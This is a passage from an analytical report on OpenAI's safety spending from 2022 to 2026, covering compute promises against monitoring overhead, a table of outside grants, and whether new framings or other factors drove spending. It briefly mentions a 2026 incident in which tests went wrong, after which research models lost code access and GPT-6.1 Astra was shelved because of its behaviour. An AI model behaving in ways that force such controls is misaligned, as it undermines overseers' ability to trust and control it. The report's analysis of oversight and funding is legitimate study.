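An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute can't be compared directly with the compute that monitoring adds. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 1,000 units of compute a year. Researchers were promised 200 units a year if the promise meant 20% each year, or 50 if it meant 20% divided over the four years. Now suppose OpenAI uses 20,000 units a year in 2026, including 2,000 to run models that it monitors, and that monitoring takes 20%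 as much compute as the work being monitored. The monitors then need another 400 units, which is more than either version of the promise but only 2% of the company's compute. If OpenAI monitored only 200 units of work, the monitors would need 40, which is less than either version.

The compute also serves different purposes. The 2023 promise was for research into aligning superintelligence, whereas most of the 2026 overhead comes from running detectors and automated reviewers. The compute they use rises with the amount of monitored work, whether or not anyone learns more about alignment.

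The order in which OpenAI moved Astra projects to more secure systems is better evidence of its priorities. Its August 2026 statement says that many projects had to wait for the move, and that safety and alignment work went first. In 2024, by contrast, Kahn's sources said that OpenAI routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips.

### Grants

The table groups outside funding by the framing it fits best. It leaves out OpenAI's investments in biodefence companies, because those may earn a return.

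| Framing | Programme | Date | Sum | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, shared with Eric Schmidt | Weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability, scalable oversight |
| Preparedness | Cybersecurity Grant Program | June 2023 | $1 million | Cybersecurity |
| Preparedness | Public competition | October 2023 | $250,000 in credits | Ways someone might misuse AI to cause a catastrophe |
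| Preparedness | Open-source security | 2026 | $17 million in credits and direct support | Finding and fixing software flaws |
| Preparedness | Help for water systems | 2026 | Up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help | Defence after attacks |
| Preparedness | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September 2026 | $1 billion, mainly in subsidised access | Defence of essential services |
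| Models in use | Researcher Access Program | Continuing | Up to $1,000 in credits per applicant | Responsible deployment and effects on society |
| Return to misalignment | The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Independent alignment research |

The large difference between the announced sums for alignment and cybersecurity comes almost entirely from one $1 billion offer of access to OpenAI's products. Without it, the sums are close, at $17.5 million for alignment, including Schmidt's share, and up to $19 million for cybersecurity. The 2022 plan isn't in the table because it came with no grant programme.

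The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge would be by far the largest item here, but it also covers health. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that AI resilience would be a core focus and that the money would support independent testing, industry standards and "foundational safety research". It did not say how much would go to each.

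### Did the framing cause the spending?

If a framing caused spending, the spending should come after the announcement, go to the new subject and be hard to explain in another way. The other explanations to consider are new model capabilities, commercial interest, legal duties and changes in staff.

The law has the clearest date of these. According to TensorFeed, California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. So it can't explain much that happened before 2025. But companies sometimes act before a law requires them to, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to write their own evaluations to shape what regulators later require.

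The timing of OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan makes commercial interest and the researchers the company already had likelier explanations for the plan's framing. The alignment team had finished most of the work in the plan before publishing it, and InstructGPT was already the default product.

The case that framing caused spending is strongest for Superalignment. The Fast Grants came five months after the announcement and covered the team's own subjects, which had little immediate commercial value, and no California duty yet applied. But Sutskever's loss of influence probably explains the team's shortage of compute better than any change of framing, since OpenAI was still officially committed to the programme at the time.

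The Preparedness Framework probably explains the 2024 biology experiment and the tests of AI research ability, which measured dangers on its list. It doesn't explain the first cybersecurity grants, which came six months before the framework. It also didn't guarantee enough time for testing. Fortune's sources said staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch.

New capabilities best explain when the larger cybersecurity spending began. OpenAI had tracked hacking since 2023, but expanded its programmes after its models' scores on hacking exercises nearly tripled in late 2025. It announced the $1 billion two days after confirming that Astra had reached the Critical level. Commercial interest explains why most of that sum consisted of access to its own models. Legal duties could explain the timing of the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the return of manipulation to OpenAI's list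 of risks in May 2026, but OpenAI published no budget for either.

**Models in use.** Commercial interest is the explanation that fits best, though it can both discourage and encourage publication. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reasons not to publish research that makes their products look harmful. But once users had noticed ChatGPT's flattery and a family had sued, OpenAI had more to gain from publishing what it was doing about such problems. The lawsuit and the federal inquiry of 2025 also added legal pressure, separate from the California and EU rules on frontier AI.

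New capabilities fit the timing of OpenAI's return to misalignment research better than California's law does. The research began within months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the first of these papers appeared six months before the law was signed. One would expect the departures of 2024 to reduce the number of papers, and OpenAI's count did fall from 12 to nine in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 11 to 20. Some of OpenAI's former researchers had moved to Anthropic, but too few to account for a rise that large.

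**July to December 2026.** New capabilities, and the incident that exposed them, came before the new framing. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its research models from running code. It announced weeks later that it would require stronger evidence of alignment. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to act, since the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". California's law had been in force for six months but hadn't led OpenAI to monitor the tests that went wrong, and the state didn't sue until November. Glaese took charge of the combined safety and research teams in July, so her appointment may have affected how OpenAI responded, but the incident is enough to explain why it acted. The new framing better explains the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI made a month after the announcement because of the model's behaviour.
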